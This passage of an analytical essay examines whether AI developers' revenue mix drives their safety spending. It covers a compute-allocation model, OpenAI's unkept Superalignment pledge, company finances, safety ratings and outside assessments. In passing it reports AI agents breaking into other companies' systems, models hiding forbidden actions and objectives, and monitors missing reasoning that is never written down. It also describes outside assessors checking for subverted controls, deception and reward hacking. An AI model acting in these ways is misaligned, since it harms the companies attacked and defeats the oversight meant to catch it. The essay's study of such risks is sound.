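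Taking compute from capability research also hurts customers, because better models arrive later. The takeoff period ends later too, so customers wait longer for the lab to stop needing capability research and give them the chips it used for that work. How much this second delay hurts customers depends on how many of those chips they can use.

If customers can use all the chips freed when the takeoff period ends, their share of computing rises from 45% to 95%. Delaying that increase would lose them a lot of service, so it is better to take safety computing from customers now. H then falls by 0.084 per unit of service lost if the computing comes from customers, and by 0.062 if it comes from research. If customers can't use any of the freed chips, a delay loses them much less service. Taking computing from research then reduces H by 0.111 per unit of service lost, so research should give up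 some computing as well. The two sources reduce H equally per unit of service lost when customers can use 63.5% of all computing after the takeoff period.

Gan's main result assumes that the extra computing for safety research comes out of the share that serves customers. If the lab cuts that share from 45% to about 35% throughout, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The same total cut lowers the probability further if most of it comes early. In the best schedule Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing and falls back to 5% by the time the lab is halfway to its final capability, which lowers the probability to 51%.

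Safety work does better early because what researchers learn reduces every later danger. Customers also lose less from an early cut, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models. A much simpler rule achieves most of the benefit by giving safety research about 26% of computing until the lab is 30% of the way to its final capability, and 5% after that. This rule brings the probability to 52%.

Gan repeats the exercise from a starting point of 25%, for people who think 75% is far too high, and the best schedule brings that down to 14%. Gan assumes that safety research is equally effective in both cases, so H falls by just under half in each, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15. The second result therefore isn't separate evidence that the policy works.

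### The assumptions behind the result

The most important assumption is how much safety research achieves. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the judgement that careful regulation could reduce it to 40%. Gan models that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause produces this reduction. This implies that each month of safety research at its normal 5% share cuts all later danger by about 8%. Nobody has measured such an effect, and if the true figure were 1%, extra safety computing would achieve much less.

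Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing and that the rest has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. In one test where the danger continues and the lab has to choose fixed shares in advance, customer-funded safety still leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe.

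Whether extra computing for safety should come from customers or from capability research also depends on how much research starts with. If research starts with more than 64% of computing, the extra should come from research, even if customers could use every freed chip. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. If all of that were research, Anthropic should take the extra computing from research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so research's share could be below 64%.

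How customers value computing matters at least as much. Gan assumes that customers who get four times the computing get twice the value. If they gain less than that from extra computing, a lab should take more from research, because the computing its customers have left is very valuable to them. If they gain more, delay does more harm and the lab should take computing from customers in more cases. Gan calls this assumption "a choice about how services are valued, not an estimate".

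The model has no prices or investors, so it compares lost services but can't show who pays financially. It also assumes that computing power taken from capability research goes to safety. At OpenAI in August, most of the processors taken from Astra went to training and experiments on other models, which would have given Gan's lab little of the benefit.

### The 2023 pledge

Gan's regulator can see and enforce how the lab divides its computing power. OpenAI had no such regulator in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people.

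OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never given the team the 20% of its computing power it had promised in July 2023, and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors.

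Spread evenly over four years, the pledge came to only 5% a year of the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. OpenAI apparently still found it too expensive to keep. No customer was paying for the research, and product teams and other research teams wanted the same chips. The eight states' lawsuits now cite the unfulfilled pledge.

### How long investors will pay

Investors can bear the cost instead of customers and researchers by paying for more chips, and OpenAI already relies heavily on investors. It expects to use $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In February it had forecast $25 billion for 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a *Financial Times* estimate that the company's operating loss, including stock-based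 pay, was about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, about 24 times Anthropic's.

OpenAI has also grown more slowly than Anthropic for much of the year. Its revenue rose by 18% in the second quarter, far less than Anthropic's. In the third quarter, it grew by nearly 50%, slightly more than Anthropic, but its run rate then stayed at around $50 billion for two months. That was almost 20% below OpenAI's forecast, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), which attributes the slowdown partly to a poor reception for GPT-6.2.

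Investors have become more cautious. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) describes investors who are frustrated by how little they can see of the company's finances and worried about how fast it spends.

OpenAI still had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to 财联社's *OpenAI“烧钱”猛如虎* (2026). That would last about two and a half years at the rate it forecasts burning cash in 2027. It faces more immediate pressure to grow fast enough to justify a valuation of $1.25 trillion, especially since Anthropic brought in $2.6 billion more cash than it spent in the third quarter.

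That pressure probably threatens pauses more than monitoring. In the invented example above, monitoring cost $1 billion a year, about 2% of the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2026. A delay could cost more: OpenAI forecasts that revenue will rise from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, and it would lose about $2.7 billion if all of that growth came two weeks late. The August pause probably cost less, since researchers kept working on other models, but a manager trying to meet the forecast would still resist another one.

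In early December, some people online claimed that OpenAI was going to cut its safety spending. The claim appears in *OpenAI连安全投入都要砍，AI失控的风险会不会更高？*, a self-published post by 数码风物志 (2026). The post names news organisations for its figures on OpenAI's finances but gives no source for the cuts, and no established outlet appears to have reported them. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed monitoring among the company's current safeguards, but OpenAI could keep monitoring and still spend less on it.

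According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists. If OpenAI did cut its safety spending, its accounts wouldn't show it. Outsiders would probably hear about it from people who had left or were willing to talk to reporters, as they did with the Superalignment team's missing processors.

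## Comparing developers by revenue mix and by kind of safety work

If customers largely decide what developers spend on safety, two developers with the same kind of customer should do similar safety work, and a developer's safety work should change when its customers do. Checking this requires figures on the staff, computing power and research each company devotes to safety. Few such figures exist, and most come from the companies themselves.

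### Safety staff and computing power

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, rates nine AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it asked each company how many full-time technical staff it had on safety research, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number. Z.ai answered "10+" and described the team's work as immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams instead, and Google DeepMind seems to have left the question blank.

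The institute also asked companies to separate product safety from longer-term research. OpenAI replied with a list of eight teams and projects, including tests for dangerous capabilities, "anti-scheming" (stopping models from secretly pursuing their own goals) and mechanistic interpretability (research into how a model computes its answers). Most of them address larger risks. But OpenAI didn't give the size of any team, and it left out the people who run age prediction or check alerts to parents, so readers can't tell from the list how the company divides its safety staff.

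Figures for computing power are even scarcer. OpenAI has said that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, but no developer appears to publish the share of its computing power that goes to safety research. The 5% share in Gan's model of an AI lab is an assumption.

### The claim that safety gets 1% to 8% of spending

The claim that safety gets 1% to 8% of AI developers' spending has no traceable source and is best ignored. The figure can't be calculated from public accounts, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's don't list safety spending separately, and the companies that could supply headcounts haven't done so.

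A range like this is also very easy to produce by guessing. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's prospectus, reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, which puts the company's costs at about $34 billion a year. If Anthropic had 300 safety researchers who each received the average employee's stock-based pay and used a tenth of the average employee's share of computing, they would cost about $350 million a year, or 1% of all costs. If each used twice the average share, they would cost $2.3 billion, or 7%. The two estimates differ only in how much computing the researchers are assumed to use, which no outsider can check.

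### What the developers publish

The most careful count of company safety papers is now more than two years old. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Oscar Delaney and colleagues, 2024) covers every relevant paper that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It counts 80 papers, slightly less than one a month per company on average, and sorts them into nine approaches.

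The review can't show what share of safety spending goes to catastrophic risk, because it included only papers about preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. It would have excluded a paper on filtering abusive messages, for example. It also covers a period when agents were a minor product.

Its analysis of incentives is more useful here. Delaney and colleagues looked for approaches on which the companies had published little and were unlikely to gain a stronger incentive to publish more. One was "model organisms of misalignment", which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous flaw so they can study it. No customer wants to buy such a model, but in March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged other teams to find it. One paper doesn't refute the analysis, but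 it shows that a company will sometimes do the research even when the commercial incentive is weak.

Anthropic's website gives a newer count. Anthropic's *Research* page lists 232 posts by seven teams:

| Team | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 50 | 22% |
| Frontier Red Team (tests how dangerous models could be) | 39 | 17% |
| Interpretability | 35 | 15% |
| Societal Impacts | 30 | 13% |
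| Engineering | 30 | 13% |
| Economics | 28 | 12% |
| Science | 20 | 9% |

The first three teams wrote 53% of the posts. This is an upper estimate of the share about catastrophic risk, because the Alignment team also works on the product. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the team develops the "ideal persona" for Claude as well as studying the risks of AI models. Excluding all of the team's posts lowers the share to 32%.

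Neither figure is a share of the safety budget, because product-safety staff publish little and posts vary a lot in cost. Still, Anthropic plainly pays for a lot of research that its customers haven't asked for.

### How outsiders rate them

For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators and graded each company in six areas. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0.

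One area, current harms, covers safety benchmarks, privacy and real incidents. Another, existential safety, covers plans and research for keeping very capable AI under control. Seven of the nine companies did worse on existential safety than on current harms, and the other two, xAI and Mistral, failed both. This fits the theory that customers pay mainly for protection against harms they can see.

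However, existential safety may simply be harder to score well on. Developers can filter hateful text with existing methods, but nobody yet knows how to control an AI much smarter than people, so a developer might spend heavily on existential safety and still get a D.

The index has other weaknesses as a guide to spending. Experts graded policies, tests and published research, and a company can write a good policy without spending much to carry it out. On two indicators, companies also get credit for cooperating with the institute, by answering its survey and by endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. The index uses evidence only up to June 3, 2026, so it leaves out the July break-in and the monitoring that OpenAI built afterwards.

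### Six developers side by side

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) separately examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against those companies. Each company gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning.

The table shows this and the other public evidence alongside each developer's revenue. The grades come from the Future of Life Institute, which did not rate Microsoft or Character.AI.

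| Developer | Main revenue | Overall grade | Current harms | Existential safety | Safety staff | Visible work on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Businesses, roughly 80% | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Teams named, no number | METR's assessment; 32% to 53% of research posts |
| OpenAI | Half businesses, half consumers | C (2.28) | C | D+ | Teams named, no number | METR's assessment; monitoring of training; outside assessors since November |
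| Google (DeepMind) | Advertising | C (2.01) | C | D | No answer | METR's assessment; safety framework |
| Meta | Advertising | D+ (1.32) | D- | F | Teams named, no number | METR's assessment; safety framework |
| Microsoft | Business software and cloud | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | No figure | Governance framework for its own models |
| Character.AI | Subscriptions and advertising | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | No figure | None found |

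A company's reliance on advertising is a poor guide to its grade. The developer that depends most on businesses does have the best grade, but the gap between the two advertising companies (0.69 points) is larger than the gap between Anthropic and Google (0.65 points).

Mistral, a French developer outside the table, is an even worse fit. It sells mainly to businesses, as Anthropic does, but scored 0.33, the lowest of the nine. Mistral is much smaller than Anthropic, so its budget may explain part of the gap. Still, its finish behind xAI suggests that selling to banks and hospitals is not enough to produce good safety work.

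A developer's ranking can also change while its sources of revenue stay the same. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between two editions of the index, although it still earned almost all its money from ads.

Revenue seems to matter least for safety work on catastrophic risk. Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI on current harms, but both got a D+ for existential safety. All four developers in METR's exercise agreed to let outsiders look for misalignment, whether they sold coding tools or advertising. Character.AI has no visible research on catastrophic risk, but it runs a companion app and its models aren't among the most capable, so it would have less reason to do that research whatever its source of revenue.

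### What else differs between them

The founders' beliefs may explain both a developer's safety work and its sources of revenue. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and they had safety teams before their first commercial sales in 2023. They later ruled out advertising. If the same beliefs led Anthropic to hire alignment researchers and reject advertising, someone comparing developers could wrongly attribute its alignment research to its business customers.

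The law puts similar pressure on every large developer. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. These companies have very different customers, so legal pressure is a simpler explanation for the timing than customer demand.

Larger companies can fund safety research more easily because much of it costs the same however many customers a company has. A $500 million programme would take about 0.1% of the yearly revenue of Google's parent company and 0.7% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. A small developer might not be able to afford it.

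Incidents can change a safety budget faster than any of these factors. OpenAI built its new monitoring system within weeks of the July break-in, and Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats after families sued.

Six developers are too few for any statistical method to separate the effect of revenue from at least four other explanations. Following one company over time removes some of the differences between companies, because its founders and legal form change less than its customers do.

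### OpenAI as a test over time

Consumers supplied about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in late 2024, according to its finance chief at the time, but less than half by August 2026.

| Period | Consumer share of revenue | Changes in safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | About 75% | Closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for very capable AI |
| Early 2026 | About 60% | Disbanded its small Mission Alignment team; agreed to buy the testing company Promptfoo |
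| Summer 2026 | Under half by August | Reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which OpenAI denies; expanded monitoring of its own models |
| November 2026 | About half | Admitted outside assessors |

If OpenAI seeks profit, the shift should have led it to spend more on reliability and security, but not to change its catastrophic-risk research much. Its purchase of Promptfoo fits the first prediction well, but the second is much harder to judge.

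OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, when most of its revenue came from consumers. Closures of such teams therefore began before the shift in revenue, so the table is not clear evidence that business customers reduce long-term research.

Monitoring and outside assessment arrived as OpenAI's business revenue grew, which could be evidence that business customers help. But the monitoring followed the July break-in, which would have alarmed the company whoever its customers were. If the break-in had happened in 2024, when OpenAI relied on $20 subscriptions, the company might have built much the same system.

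Team names are also a poor guide to spending. When a company closes a team, the work may stop, or the team's members may continue it elsewhere, in which case spending might not change. OpenAI still named preparedness among its safety teams in its answers to the Future of Life Institute, which published them in July. The team reportedly closed that same month.

The company's grade in the index fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. The drop is also weak evidence about the role of revenue, because the institute had added indicators on major incidents and military use, and most other companies' grades fell or stayed the same.

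OpenAI's consumer revenue also kept growing in dollars while its share of total revenue fell. OpenAI therefore had as much commercial reason as before to protect ChatGPT's users, and lawsuits gave it more. A better test would need a developer that, unlike OpenAI, had shrinking consumer revenue and provided a yearly safety budget divided by type.

### Research that no customer ordered

Revenue can pay for catastrophic-risk research even if customers don't care about it, most simply through spare cash. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. An annual research budget of $1 billion would be less than 1% of that cash.

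But most of this money came from investors. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu, but it lost money in the quarters before and after. Its customers helped indirectly, because investors would be unlikely to have invested $141 billion without fast-growing sales.

Anthropic also has less cash to spare than it appears to. Huxiu puts its computing commitments at more than $530 billion over eight to ten years, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure averages at least $53 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third-quarter pace. If growth stopped, Anthropic would have to pay those bills before anything optional.

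Safety research can also help a developer hire. Some of the best AI researchers want to work on alignment, or at least somewhere that takes it seriously. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, joined Anthropic the same month he resigned. A developer that closes its alignment teams could lose such researchers to a rival, along with some of the engineers who admire them.

Anthropic's stock-based pay came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. If its reputation let it pay the same people 3% less in stock, it would save about $130 million a year at that rate, enough to fund a serious research team. The 3% is a made-up figure for illustration, and good evidence on how much pay researchers would give up is hard to find. The savings also depend on researchers believing in the work, so they wouldn't last long if the developer gave the team no chips.

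### What the owners are free to choose

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can spend on research that lowers profit. Unusually, a group of trustees with no financial stake, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of its board, according to the cover of its prospectus. A special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

Ordinary shareholders would therefore struggle to force a cut in safety research. But the arrangement protects the founders' freedom to choose, so outsiders could also do little if the founders decided that alignment research was a waste of computing power. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

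The public purpose is also vague enough to justify many different budgets. The Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when "the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic's clearest costly choice so far has been to refuse the Defense Department, and the courts reduced the loss.

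Owners can also give away part of their stake. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and that its founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. Sales to customers raise the value of the shares, and so the value of these gifts.

OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to what it calls AI resilience. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI says that resilience includes independent testing and foundational safety research, but it also cites the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests products for children. The $25 billion therefore covers much more than catastrophic risk. But if only 4% of it went to research on catastrophic risk, that would be $1 billion, which is probably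 more than most customers would agree to pay for.

### Slowing down only with the rest of the industry

The most expensive safety measure is to develop AI more slowly, and Anthropic isn't willing to do this alone for long. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic promises to let in outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. In the prospectus, Anthropic also describes a plan to have Claude do more and more of the work of building its successors, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

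An owner who would happily pay for a research team might refuse to slow down, because a pause could cost more. Anthropic's revenue grew by about $5.4 billion between the second quarter and the third. If it kept growing at that pace, and a pause delayed all of its growth by one month, the company would lose roughly $1.8 billion in revenue in every later quarter until it caught up. The imagined team of 300 researchers would cost between $350 million and $2.3 billion a year. The estimate of lost revenue assumes that no customer leaves for a rival during the pause, so it is probably too low.

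Anthropic paused some training in the summer after its agents broke into other companies' systems, so it will accept short delays. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. Anthropic and OpenAI now endorse a slowdown if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can check.

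There is a reasonable argument for this condition, since a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one and leave the world no safer. But a condition that requires agreement between American and Chinese companies may never be met, and a developer can endorse it in the meantime without giving anything up. The four developers have different revenue mixes, yet all of them retreated, which suggests that competition explains the retreat better than any particular kind of customer does.

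### Interpretability with a shorter horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team had spent years trying to explain completely how neural networks work. In December 2026, it shifted more effort to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The change could easily look like a response to commercial pressure, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at about the same time, and investors generally like research that produces useful results soon.

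Lindsey gives convincing safety reasons for the change. Anthropic's models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models. A monitor that reads only their text may therefore miss what they are planning. Claude had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what it had been "thinking" at the time. A method that might explain the whole model ten years from now would not help with either problem.

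According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus similarly warns investors that the company's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Claude also does a growing share of the company's safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to catch it. Anthropic lists these dangers to the public as risks to its business as well.

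Google DeepMind provides the best evidence against a commercial explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how its interpretability team had made much the same change by December 2025, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring whether their methods worked. DeepMind belongs to an advertising company and Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so a better explanation than revenue is that researchers at both were disappointed to find that fully explaining a neural network is extremely hard.

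The change may still affect customers' willingness to fund different kinds of research. A tool that finds the cause of unwanted behaviour could also make agents more reliable, which businesses pay for. Research that won't be useful for many years has fewer supporters in a company that is short of chips. Lindsey's team still does basic science, studying how models think and how their training generalises, but a very long project now has to compete with urgent investigations.

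### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its safety work from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Altman promised this in September, after Anthropic had made a similar promise. OpenAI says the programme fulfils a commitment it made under an agreement with the White House. The programme therefore seems to be a response to a rival and a government, and customers don't appear to have asked for it.

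Much of the work concerns catastrophic risk directly:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert the systems meant to align or control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
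- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The assessments cost little, given what they could reveal. Apollo's six people amount to two person-years of work. At $1 million per person-year, this would cost $2 million, or about 0.01% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. OpenAI has more to lose if an assessor finds something embarrassing or a secret leaks.

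That probably explains why the terms are narrower than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Assessors get access to selected models, data and staff discussions, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz considers the partners credible and the investigations worthwhile, but says OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's pledge.

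The programme's six-week visit is also shorter than outside researchers recommend. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from GovAI, an AI policy research institute, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. A six-week visit lets a developer prepare beforehand and relax afterwards. But this is a first phase, and OpenAI would have found a pilot with guaranteed renewal harder to accept.

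OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.
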